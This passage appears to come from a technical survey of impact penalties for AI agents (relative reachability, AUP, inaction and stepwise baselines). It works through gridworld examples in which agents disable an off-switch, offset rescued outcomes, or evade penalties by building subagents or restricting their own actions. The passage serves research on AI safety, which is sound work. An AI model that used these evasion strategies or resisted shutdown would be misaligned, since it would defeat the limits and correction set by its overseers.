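A formula that ruled out all offsetting would also prevent some useful behaviour. In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so the agent should undo its earlier action by closing the door. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to do so, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had stayed at home. The stepwise inaction baseline removes both this incentive and the incentive to put the rescued vase back. Its problem with delayed effects needs separate treatment.

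Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so it may undo the effects of opening it. Saving the vase on the belt is the whole purpose of the other task, so the agent should not undo that result.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same distinction and explain why the wrong kind of offsetting occurs. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but the purpose of the task is a later consequence, that the vase stays whole. Designers rarely assign a reward to every such consequence. An unrewarded consequence still differs from the baseline, so the agent only receives a penalty for it.

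Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is safe, instead of once for lifting it. In the earlier example, the penalty at each of those steps is 3, so the reward has to be more than 3. With a reward of 1 per step, the agent would lose 2 at every step and never rescue the vase, but with a reward of 5, it would gain 2 per step and keep the vase safe for all 18 steps. A designer who raises β also has to raise this reward.

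Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other damage. In the example, the surplus of 2 per step would make up for the penalty on up to 0.2 of further measured change at every step, if keeping the vase safe required it. Many tasks also have no single completion state, because the agent receives its reward bit by bit. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

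### A causal rule

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to their effects. The designer marks the goal state in the graph. The agent may not interfere with anything the goal state causes, but it may offset the other effects of its actions.

This rule gives the right answer in both vase examples. In the belt example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt. Achieving that keeps the vase whole, so the agent is not allowed to break it. In the house example, the goal is for the agent to be at the shop. The open door helps it get there, but being at the shop doesn't cause the wind to break the vase, so the agent can close the door. The rule could also handle the pink cars if the graph separates the colour of the paint from the machines in it. The goal is for the cars to be pink, and this causes people to notice the colour. The machines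 cause the copying, so the AI would be free to stop it.

The rule needs a causal graph of everything the agent might affect, and somebody has to supply or learn it. Lindner and colleagues also say that extending the rule to tasks without a goal state remains an open question. A goal can also have bad consequences of its own. If switching off a nuclear plant causes a release of radioactivity, the rule would forbid the AI to prevent the release because it follows from the goal state.

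### Whether a formula can do without values

Undiscounted relative reachability, which passed the vase level, seems to avoid these judgements. It also handles the door correctly. The agent has lost no states while the vase in the house is whole, but it permanently loses some if the wind breaks the vase, so it has a reason to close the door.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 50 for bringing a person a meal that would otherwise have stayed in the fridge. The meal can be in the fridge, on the table or eaten. All three states remain reachable until the person eats it. After that only one is reachable, so the measured change rises from 0 to 0.67 and stays there for the rest of the run. The robot does better if it collects the reward and takes the plate away before the person starts eating.

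In both cases, the agent makes an irreversible event possible and can avoid a penalty by preventing it. The formula treats the wind and the person's appetite alike, because each removes states that were reachable before. People want the agent to prevent one event and allow the other, but a measure based only on reachable states cannot represent that preference.

Each proposal that does better gets this information from a person. Krakovna and colleagues put it in the task reward, Armstrong and Levinstein in the announcement, and Lindner and colleagues in the choice of goal state. Lindner and colleagues also argue that an impact penalty would discourage good effects that nobody planned, such as when an agent finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. They conclude that a deviation measure needs some notion of which effects are good, and that specifying one is still an open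 problem.

The amount of information required may be manageable. The Arbital entry suggests that a task might have only a few good consequences that need an exemption. For a cancer cure, these would include people noticing that they feel healthier, and more people being alive and using resources. The AI could then minimise everything else. The entry also suggests using the measure as an alarm that shows operators a plan's large effects before the AI carries it out. Lindner and colleagues likewise suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer for feedback.

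But an alarm based on the final measured change would miss offsetting. The plan to cure cancer and then kill a million people produces no measured change in total deaths. To catch it, the operators would have to see the million deaths prevented and the million deaths caused as separate effects, before the formula cancelled them out.

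## Charging one action at a time: delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting because it penalizes each action once, in the step in which the agent takes it. In the example of the rescued vase, lifting the vase off the belt has a measured change of 0.3, so the penalty is 3 at β = 10. At the next step, the formula compares the world with one in which the agent lifted the vase and then did nothing. The vase is off the belt in both, so there is no further penalty and the agent ends with 50 − 3 = 47. Putting the vase back would be a new action with its own penalty, so it could never raise the total. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline kept the vase safe under all eight versions of the deviation measure.

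Under this baseline, doing nothing is never penalized, because when the agent's latest action is a no-op, the actual state and the baseline state are the same and the measured change is 0. In AUP, the two Q-values in each difference are then both Qₖ(s, ∅) and cancel. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly for this reason. But this is also a weakness, because an agent can start a process or build a helper, then wait without penalty while the harm happens.

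### Harm that arrives later

Suppose a robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. The deviation measure d counts broken vases.

| Step | Robot | Actual state | Stepwise baseline | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | puts the vase on the belt | whole | whole | 0 |
| 2 | waits | whole | whole | 0 |
| 3 | waits | broken | broken | 0 |

The robot has broken a vase and received no penalty. At step 1 the damage has not happened yet, and at step 3 it would happen even if the robot skipped its latest action. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome.

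A measure based on reachable states would do better with the falling vase. Once the vase is in the air, the agent can no longer save it, so the measure records the loss at once. But while the vase is on the belt, the agent can still lift it off, so every state remains reachable. The measure therefore misses harm that the agent could still prevent but won't.

### The off-switch in Correction

Turner and colleagues ran into this problem in a gridworld called Correction, which tests whether an agent lets people switch it off. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless the agent disables an off-switch by touching it. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish its task.

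Turner and colleagues explain the difficulty with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is on, and a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the off-switch at the first step, it can collect 1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. The Q-value of the no-op is calculated as if the agent would do so, to maximize the auxiliary reward. They put this value at 0.996 × 250 = 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. (It might even be 0, since the agent is presumably still on while it waits.) If the agent kept doing nothing, it would be switched off and collect 0, and a comparison with that outcome would give a penalty of 250.

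The agent benefits from disabling the switch early. At the second step, a no-op leads straight to shutdown, so disabling the switch then would incur nearly the full penalty. Disabling it one step earlier incurs almost no penalty.

With AUP's scaling and its default λ of 0.67, a charge of 1 becomes 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003, and a charge of 250 becomes about 0.67. Reaching the goal costs another 0.67, because it ends the episode and leaves the agent unable to collect any auxiliary reward. Ignoring the discount on the task reward, the agent's choices are worth:

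| Choice | One-step comparison | Comparison with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and reach the goal | 1 − 0.003 − 0.67 = 0.33 | 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The experiments, which used 30 random auxiliary rewards, matched this arithmetic. The model-free version of AUP, which learns from experience and looks only one step ahead, disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, but it passed the other four levels. The full version, which simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing, did not disable the switch.

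The full version also plans with a perfect model, so the two agents differ in more than the comparison. But the variant with a starting-state baseline had the same planner and still disabled the switch, so better planning alone does not prevent this behavior.

### Inaction rollouts

The simulation that the full version uses is an inaction rollout. For each action the agent considers, the calculation has three steps.

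1. Take the state that the action leads to, and simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on.
2. Take the state that a no-op would have led to, and simulate the same inaction from there.
3. Compare the two simulated futures, and charge the agent for the difference now.

When the robot puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the second. The penalty therefore applies when the robot puts the vase down, two steps before the vase breaks. In Correction, the agent is still on in the first future and off in the second. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the off-switch example and again offers rollouts as a solution.

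The two groups compare the futures differently. Turner and colleagues look at a single point, nine steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step and give the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. These weights add up to 1. If a harm of size 1 appears after n steps and is permanent, the charge is

(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …) = γⁿ

The table shows the charge for a broken vase when γ is 0.99.

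| Vase breaks after | One-step comparison | Single comparison, nine steps ahead | Weighted sum | Real impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 300 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

Suppose a robot has to clear a vase out of its way and can put it on a short belt or a long one. If the penalty uses a single comparison nine steps ahead, the robot will choose any belt that takes longer than nine steps, and raising β won't change this because the penalty is zero. The weighted sum has no such cut-off, but it still favours the longest belt. A designer could make up for the 0.05 by raising β twentyfold, but this would also multiply the penalty for every immediate effect by twenty.

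Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) name the length of the rollout as one of the baseline's two main problems. Turner and colleagues found that the length made no difference to their results as long as it covered the relevant events. But their runs lasted at most 20 steps, and they had designed the harm themselves. A designer who doesn't know what the harm will be can't know how long it will take to appear.

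Rollouts also need a model of the world, but only to predict what happens when the agent does nothing, which is easier than predicting the results of every possible action. Both groups still gave their agents a perfect model. The recursive formula that Krakovna and colleagues use for the weighted sum also assumes a deterministic world. The off-switch level involves chance, so they couldn't test the formula there. The evidence that rollouts solve the off-switch problem therefore comes from one gridworld and the simpler comparison.

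A rollout can also penalize an agent for harm that will never happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it does nothing after taking off, so it can't prepare to land, and it is penalized for the bad landing even if it would actually land safely. They suggest simulating the agent's policy after the action instead of inaction. This requires a model of the effects of the agent's later actions, and it makes the penalty for one action depend on the rest of the policy, which changes during training.

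The same assumption causes a problem in the example of the open door, where the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty of, say, 5 when it opens the door. If it then leaves the door open, it receives no further penalty, because the broken vase is now the default.

If the agent closes the door, a deviation measure that counts only losses adds no further penalty. The total is 5 either way, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A measure that also counts gains, as AUP does, counts the saved vase as another change and adds a further penalty of 5, so the agent does better by letting the vase break. In tasks like this, rollouts penalize the harm but don't give the agent a reason to prevent it.

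In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopted Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline and proposed a variant with rollouts. By 2020, the door example had led them to recommend the plain inaction baseline instead, and they relied on the task reward to prevent the wrong kind of offsetting.

### Harm that doing nothing would cause

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where doing nothing, unlike in the examples so far, is itself harmful. An agent is driving a car on a winding road, and a no-op at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

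A small version of the example has four states, since the car is either whole or wrecked and the coffee is either in the cup or spilled. Neither the wreck nor the spill can be undone. The car is in a bend, and a no-op wrecks it and spills the coffee at once. The table gives the measured change under undiscounted relative reachability, first counting only losses and then counting both losses and gains.

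| Agent's behaviour | Reachable states | Losses only | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers carefully | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If only losses count, all three actions receive the same penalty, so it no longer protects anything that a crash would destroy. Counting gains makes things worse, because careful driving then receives the largest penalty. Spilling the coffee first reduces the penalty by 0.5β at each step of the bend, and crashing avoids it altogether. Wainwright and Eckersley warn of the same result, in which an agent takes its hands off the wheel because this seems least disruptive.

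Rollouts don't help here. If the agent steers now and then does nothing for the rest of the simulation, the car crashes at the next bend. It also crashes if the agent does nothing now. Both futures end with a wrecked car and spilled coffee, so comparing them far enough ahead shows no difference, however the agent drove.

The plain inaction baseline avoids this problem if the car was parked when the agent started, because the car would have stayed parked. But Lindner and colleagues note that this baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that is harmful to interrupt suddenly. An agent that controls a chemical reactor or holds a patient's artery closed would face the same problem.

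The obvious fix is a better default than doing nothing. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. The coffee would stay in the cup under that default, so spilling it would count as a change. They add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Following the road, for example, means staying in lane, keeping a distance and stopping for pedestrians, and none of these rules would help with a reactor. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy for each case, but they say this can take a long time and isn't always possible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone can use impact penalties for continuous control.

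A better default also exempts its own side effects from the penalty. If the car drives through puddles and splashes people on the pavement by default, the agent can splash them without penalty. The designer therefore has to check the default for side effects, which is close to the work the penalty was supposed to save.

### When the charges add up

An agent penalized only for its latest action might be able to do great damage in many small steps. This depends on how the world changes and on the deviation measure.

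In a world where nothing changes on its own, the penalties for separate actions add up to the penalty for the total damage. If a robot breaks three vases one after another, undiscounted relative reachability gives penalties of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their sum is 0.875, the same as the penalty when the state with all three vases broken is compared with the starting state.

The general reason is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. When only the agent changes the environment, each penalty is the distance between one state and the next, so the penalties add up to at least the distance between the first state and the last. They can add up to more, as when a robot moves a chair and later puts it back. The attainable-utility measure also satisfies the rule because it adds up absolute differences in value.

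Some plausible measures don't obey the triangle inequality. If d is the square of the distance, moving a wall 10 centimetres in one step incurs a penalty of 100, but moving it 1 centimetre in each of ten steps incurs a total penalty of only 10. A measure that ignores changes below some tolerance is even worse, because an agent can stay under the tolerance at every step and incur no penalty. A fixed baseline would eventually catch this, once the total displacement exceeded the tolerance, but the stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at each step.

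The charges can also fall short with an ordinary distance if earlier actions keep having effects. Suppose a robot opens a valve by one notch in each of four steps and then waits. Each open notch adds 1 centimetre of water to a cellar per step, and d is the difference in water level.

| Step | Robot | Level if it had never acted | Level if it had skipped this step | Actual level | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
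| 1 | opens a notch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | opens a notch | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | opens a notch | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | opens a notch | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | waits | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

After five steps the robot has been penalized for 4 centimetres of water, but the cellar holds 14. It was penalized for what each notch added in its first step, while what the notch added later became part of the baseline. From then on the water rises by 4 centimetres per step without penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that the inaction baseline doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Here, the inaction baseline stays at zero.

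Rollouts that run to the end of step 5 would close the gap. The penalties would be 5 for the first notch, 4 for the second, 3 for the third and 2 for the fourth, for a total of 14. But these rollouts would not count any water that comes in after step 5.

*All’s Well That Ends Well* (2022) takes a different approach and proves that its total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, each step's charge is

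γ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

The baseline does not have to restart at every step here. With the inaction baseline and no discounting, the agent is penalized whenever it moves further from the world in which it never acted and credited whenever it moves closer. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so only the final distance remains. In the cellar, the penalties would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, a total of 14, and the robot would be penalized for the rising water even while it waited.

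But the refund also restores the incentive to offset. The agent that rescues the vase and keeps it ends with 50 − 3 = 47, while the one that puts it back and lets it break recovers the 3 and ends with 50. This difference is much smaller than the 45 under the repeated charge, but it is enough to make the agent offset in a gridworld where moving doesn't reduce reward. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset.

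Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. If the period is long enough to cover the trip to the shop, the agent has a reason to close the door. But it may also put the rescued vase back within the period, and harm that occurs afterwards is still not penalized. They think some offsetting is acceptable over short periods but more dangerous over long ones, because people may have made decisions that rely on the change the agent is about to undo.

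## Acting through a second machine: Armstrong's subagent example

AUP penalizes an agent for changes in what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent builds a second machine to act in its place, the penalty still measures only the agent's own abilities. The agent can keep those steady while the machine does what the penalty was supposed to prevent. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the stock-market adviser and the pair of laser AIs with Levinstein, made this argument in a series of posts in early 2020, where he calls the second machine a subagent.

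### Eight turns from the red button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a gridworld with two buttons. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot reaches the blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot reaches the red button. To make the red button matter, Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot has a small chance of escaping into the real world if it spends too long nearby.

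The agent starts 8 turns from the red button. If pressing it were the agent's only goal, it would go straight there and collect a discounted reward of γ⁸, so this is its attainable value at the start. Nothing in this world changes by itself, so the inaction baseline stays at γ⁸ throughout. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains alone. If the agent is n turns from the red button, the measured change is

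d = max(γⁿ − γ⁸, 0)

With γ = 0.95, the baseline value is 0.66. When the agent is one turn from the button, its attainable value is 0.95 and the measured change is 0.29. When it is eight or more turns away, the measured change is 0.

A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. There is also a winding corridor that never brings the agent within eight turns of the red button. It ends at a one-way door, and once the agent has gone through, it can't get back to the red button. With a heavy enough penalty, an agent on its own chooses the winding corridor, which takes 28 turns.

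But three robot parts lie beside the agent. If it assembles them into a subagent, the subagent can reach the blue button through the short corridor in 9 turns. The task reward doesn't depend on which robot presses the button. If building takes b turns, the agent's return is γ⁹⁺ᵇ, compared with γ²⁸ for the winding corridor.

| Turns spent building | Return with a subagent | Return by the winding corridor |
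|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The subagent is the better choice whenever 9 + b is less than 28, that is, when building it takes fewer than 19 turns. This holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1, provided that building it incurs no penalty.

The example meets the test for gaming. With no penalty, the agent would walk down the short corridor itself and save the time spent building the subagent. With the penalty, a robot still walks past the red button, but the measured change is zero. A larger penalty weight can even make using the subagent the better option. If Armstrong removes the one-way door, the last part of the winding corridor is within eight turns of the red button, so the agent incurs a penalty for walking there. It incurs none if it stays where it started and the subagent walks instead.

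### Why the subagent's position doesn't count

When the subagent stands next to the red button, it could press the button in one move, so its own attainable value is 0.95. But the formula uses the agent's attainable value, which is still 0.66 because the agent is still eight turns away.

This works only if the agent has given up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", shouting would be the agent's quickest way to get the red button pressed. Its attainable value would rise to 0.95, and the measured change would be 0.29, the same as if the agent stood in the subagent's place. To avoid this, the agent has to fix the subagent's program in advance and make it hard to change.

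The natural fix is to include the subagent's attainable value in the penalty, which would require a way to identify a subagent and calculate what else it could have done. Armstrong points out that the subagent may have no choices. It could be a simple machine that only moves straight ahead, or even a boulder that the agent has set rolling. Nobody can sensibly calculate what the boulder could achieve if it "decided" to turn south, because its momentum determines its path, just as a simple machine's program completely determines where it goes.

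A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considers another repair, penalizing the agent for the attainable value itself instead of comparing it with the no-op. The commenter expects this to give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Naiff and Goel note that an agent may not need to build a subagent, since it could persuade a person to act on its behalf. A penalty that counted everything this person did would bring back clinginess.

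### Building without a penalty

Under the stepwise baseline, a no-op incurs no penalty. An agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing for the rest of the run can therefore be penalized only for the steps of building it, whatever the subagent does.

In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent assembles the subagent without legs, installs its program and then attaches the legs. The program makes the subagent wait two turns before doing whatever else the agent has programmed. At every stage, the agent can still reach the red button fastest by walking there itself. Its attainable value is therefore the same whether it continues building or pauses, so the measured change is zero.

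AUP normally uses several auxiliary rewards, and Armstrong gives a more general program for that case. The agent reveals its current policy to the subagent. If the agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary reward, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise, the subagent acts freely.

This exploits the way the formula calculates Q-values. Suppose the Q-values for the no-op are 10 and 6. The formula calculates the Q-values for building the subagent as if the agent will pursue one of the two auxiliary rewards from the next step. If the agent did that, the subagent would dismantle itself, so the Q-values are again 10 and 6 and the penalty is zero. But the agent never pursues either reward, so the subagent keeps operating. If building the subagent uses up materials or time, its program can have it help the agent just enough to make up the difference.

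This argument treats building the subagent as a single action. Armstrong says the weakest part of the case is the assumption that an agent could get through all the intermediate steps without a penalty. The gridworld shows that it can in some circumstances. For the general case, Armstrong argues that no one has proved it impossible and that a superintelligent agent would be ingenious. These points make the exploit plausible but don't establish it.

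Flo had a different doubt. Once an agent can build subagents, its attainable values may depend mainly on which ones it can build. If a machine for a single auxiliary goal is easier to make than a powerful general one, using the materials for the general one could lower all the attainable values and incur a large penalty. Armstrong replied that a capable agent would look for a subagent it could build without changing those values.

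*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* shows what could happen if the exploit works. The blue button is at the end of a very long corridor, and alcoves along the way contain squares that permanently give a robot the power to teleport anywhere. The agent can reach the red button only by teleporting, so its attainable value rises as it gets closer to an alcove. The penalty works on a lone agent, which zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest alcove. But if walking takes at least three turns longer than building a subagent, the agent does better to build one. The subagent goes straight to an alcove, gains the power that the penalty was meant to prevent, and teleports to the blue button.

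### What still constrains the subagent

Inaction rollouts remove some of this freedom. The agent does nothing in the simulation, and it also plans to do nothing in reality once the subagent is active. The subagent therefore sees the same behaviour in both cases, so the agent cannot program it to behave well only in the simulation. Armstrong concludes that the stepwise baseline then works like an inaction baseline that begins when the agent creates the subagent.

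This works only if the rollout simulates inaction. If it simulated some other policy, the agent could program the subagent to preserve the agent's attainable values while the agent followed that policy, and to act freely as soon as the agent did anything else.

Krakovna argues that, with inaction rollouts, the penalty for creating a subagent would reflect whatever the subagent does afterward. Armstrong replies, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that this may not be enough to stop the agent from creating one. Designers will set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful. Creating a subagent then only has to incur a smaller penalty than the safe ways of doing the task, and a subagent can adjust the attainable values much more finely than most actions can.

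Krakovna agrees that this is the right comparison and adds a reason why building the subagent might incur a smaller penalty. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize the agent every time it turns the wheel. An agent that builds a machine to drive the car incurs a penalty once and then does nothing.

Under a plain inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the formula penalizes gains, losses or both.

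A penalty on gains lets the subagent stand beside the red button but not press it. Suppose the button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot passing through has to step on it. The agent starts seven turns from the button, with an attainable value of 0.70. As the subagent approaches the button, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, so its attainable value rises to 1 and it incurs a penalty. The agent therefore has to send the subagent the long way round.

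This restriction is much weaker than the original one, which keeps the agent from becoming able to press the button easily. The subagent only has to refrain from pressing it. Armstrong illustrates the weakness with a slightly different auxiliary reward, which a robot earns only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk across the button if it pauses there for one extra turn, which makes the number even. The agent still can't cross without a penalty, because its attainable value is calculated as if it would leave the button at the best moment for the auxiliary reward.

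With a penalty on losses, the subagent helps less. In Armstrong's example, the agent is 15 turns from the red button, with an attainable value of 0.46, and the subagent can walk only if the agent gives up its own legs. Without legs, the agent can't reach the red button, so its attainable value falls to 0 and it incurs a penalty. Having the subagent press the red button doesn't help, because the reward is available only once and the attainable value is 0 afterwards. The agent can avoid the penalty if the subagent obeys its orders. It then loses no ability, because it could order the subagent to press the red button, but it sends the subagent to the blue one instead.

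So a penalty on losses still makes the agent preserve its abilities, either directly or through a machine it controls. Armstrong therefore thinks the argument is a weaker objection to relative reachability than to AUP. Naiff and Goel are less reassured, because a penalty on losses does not stop an agent from gaining power, and a very powerful agent can do great damage and still be able to reach as many goals as before. For example, an agent that could make a perfect copy of any vase could break one without making any state unreachable.

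If the formula penalizes both gains and losses, the agent needs partial control of the subagent. Suppose the agent's attainable value in the baseline is γ⁸ and it has given the subagent its only legs. The subagent must then stay within eight squares of the red button and press it if commanded, always taking exactly eight turns, however close it is. This keeps the attainable value at γ⁸ even as the subagent walks past the button.

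The table summarises Armstrong's conclusions for stepwise penalties without rollouts and for the plain inaction baseline. The first row covers measures that compare features of the world directly and don't refer to the agent's abilities.

| What the formula penalizes | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline | What still constrains the subagent under the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
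| Changes in features of the world | Penalty fails | Penalty holds | Its effects count as much as the agent's own |
| Losses of ability | Penalty fails | Penalty holds | The agent must keep its abilities, if only by giving orders |
| Gains in ability | Penalty fails | Penalty mostly fails | It must not bring about the auxiliary goals itself |
| Gains and losses | Penalty fails | Penalty mostly fails | It must meet both of the conditions for gains and losses |

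The whole stepwise column fails because the agent can do nothing while the subagent works. Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline was the main cause and listed the subagent problem among that baseline's flaws, along with the car on the winding road. But going back to the inaction baseline also brings back the incentive to break the rescued vase.

### Evading the penalty without a subagent

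Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can evade a penalty on its future abilities by restricting its own future actions. The restriction can be physical, part of the agent's program, or the result of closing off some future option.

In the gridworld, the agent could make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then go down the short corridor past the red button without becoming able to press it. Its attainable value would not rise above γ⁸, so a penalty on gains would be zero, even though the agent would have taken the path the penalty was meant to prevent.

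If the penalty also counts losses, the restriction has to be more precise. Suppose the agent wears a lock that prevents it from turning and takes seven time steps to open. When it stands next to the red button, it needs eight time steps to open the lock and move onto the button, so its attainable value is the same as at the start. To keep that value constant along the corridor, the agent would have to adjust the delay at every square.

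A subagent is a convenient way to make such adjustments. In the extreme case Armstrong describes, the subagent encloses the agent like a box and would obey the agent's orders in circumstances that never arise. This leaves the agent's measured abilities unchanged, while the subagent is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions.

### Turner's revised formula

Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP, accepted that an agent could prevent the formula from accurately measuring the agent's real power, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement. Turner published a revised penalty three days after Armstrong's illustrated summary.

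Turner's diagnosis was that agents gain power in order to do better at their own task, while AUP measures power by other goals. An agent can therefore become far better at its task while a subagent holds the auxiliary values constant. Turner proposed to use the task reward R itself as the yardstick:

λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

Here Q_R is the Q-value for the task reward. Since the task reward is now also used to measure impact, the agent can't get better at the task while the measured value stays the same.

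One objection is that the agent doesn't maximise R. It maximises R minus the penalty, and perhaps its ability to do that could grow while its ability to earn R appeared constant. Turner answers with an inequality. If V_R(s) is the best expected total of the task reward from state s, and V_AUP(s) is the best expected total of the penalised reward, then in every state

V_AUP(s) ≤ V_R(s)

The penalty is never negative, so no policy earns more after the penalty than before it. If the formula keeps V_R low, V_AUP must be low too.

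The inequality only sets an upper limit. If V_R is 10 and V_AUP is 2 because the agent expects heavy penalties, the agent can raise V_AUP to 10 by finding a way around the penalties, without changing V_R. Turner mentions this possibility in a footnote but doesn't consider it a serious problem.

Turner then made three more changes. The first formula penalized the agent even for the reward it earned at once, so he removed the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could earn afterwards. He also divided by the cost of waiting one step instead of by Q_R(s, ∅), because the old denominator shrank the penalty as the agent grew more powerful. Finally, he penalized only gains, so that the agent could use up an opportunity without a penalty. The result is

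λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

where s′ is the state after the chosen action and s″ is the state after a no-op. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

Suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away and γ is 0.9. The attainable reward is 0.81 now. It will be 0.9 after a step towards the goal and 0.81 after a no-op, a difference of 0.09. Waiting one step lowers the discounted reward from 0.81 to 0.729, a loss of 0.081. The fraction is 0.09/0.081, or about 1.1, so the penalty for the step is about 1.1λ.

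Turner tested the formula in Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. The original model-free agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the revised one did so only up to 0.125. This is an improvement, but the example suggests that it comes from penalizing ordinary progress towards the goal. Whenever waiting only delays the reward, each step towards the goal incurs a penalty of λ/γ, which is close to λ when γ is close to 1. The last step incurs no penalty because no reward remains after it. An agent that has to take eight penalized steps to get a reward of 1 will therefore give up when λ exceeds about 0.125 (1/8), whether or not there is an off-switch on the way.

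### The replies to Turner

Krakovna raised the same concern in more general terms. She expected that setting the task reward against itself would produce an agent that either does nothing or maximises its reward, depending on λ. She also objected that the revised formula can't prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. Her example is an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The AI would be penalised for reading a biology textbook, but not if a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, because the pandemic wouldn't make it any better at designing viruses.

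Turner agreed that the formula was unsuitable for side effects like those in SafeLife. It was meant for a superintelligent agent, which he expected to do most of its damage by gaining power. Krakovna doubted that expectation too, because a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone seizing power.

Armstrong showed that a subagent could also defeat the revised formula. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent, and building it is close to the best way of earning the task reward. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent's program makes it restrain the agent for one turn before starting the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts at once. The subagent starts on the same turn in both cases, so the agent's attainable task reward is the same whether it builds or pauses, and the measured change is zero. After that,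 the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

Turner added this argument to his post and accepted that an agent could undermine AUP if it could place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. The problem had survived all his changes, which he took as some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the earlier ones. Critics had declared AUP doomed several times before, and he had usually found that the fault was in a design choice he could change.

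Turner still defended the idea behind the formula, that an agent should pursue its objective without becoming more able to pursue it. He compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, replied that he understood this instruction only because it named particular things the manager couldn't do, and even then he wasn't sure whether it allowed the manager to repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. He also didn't see what it would mean to work towards a cure for cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and said he would return to them. Unless the idea can be stated more precisely, it is hard to know whether any formula captures it.

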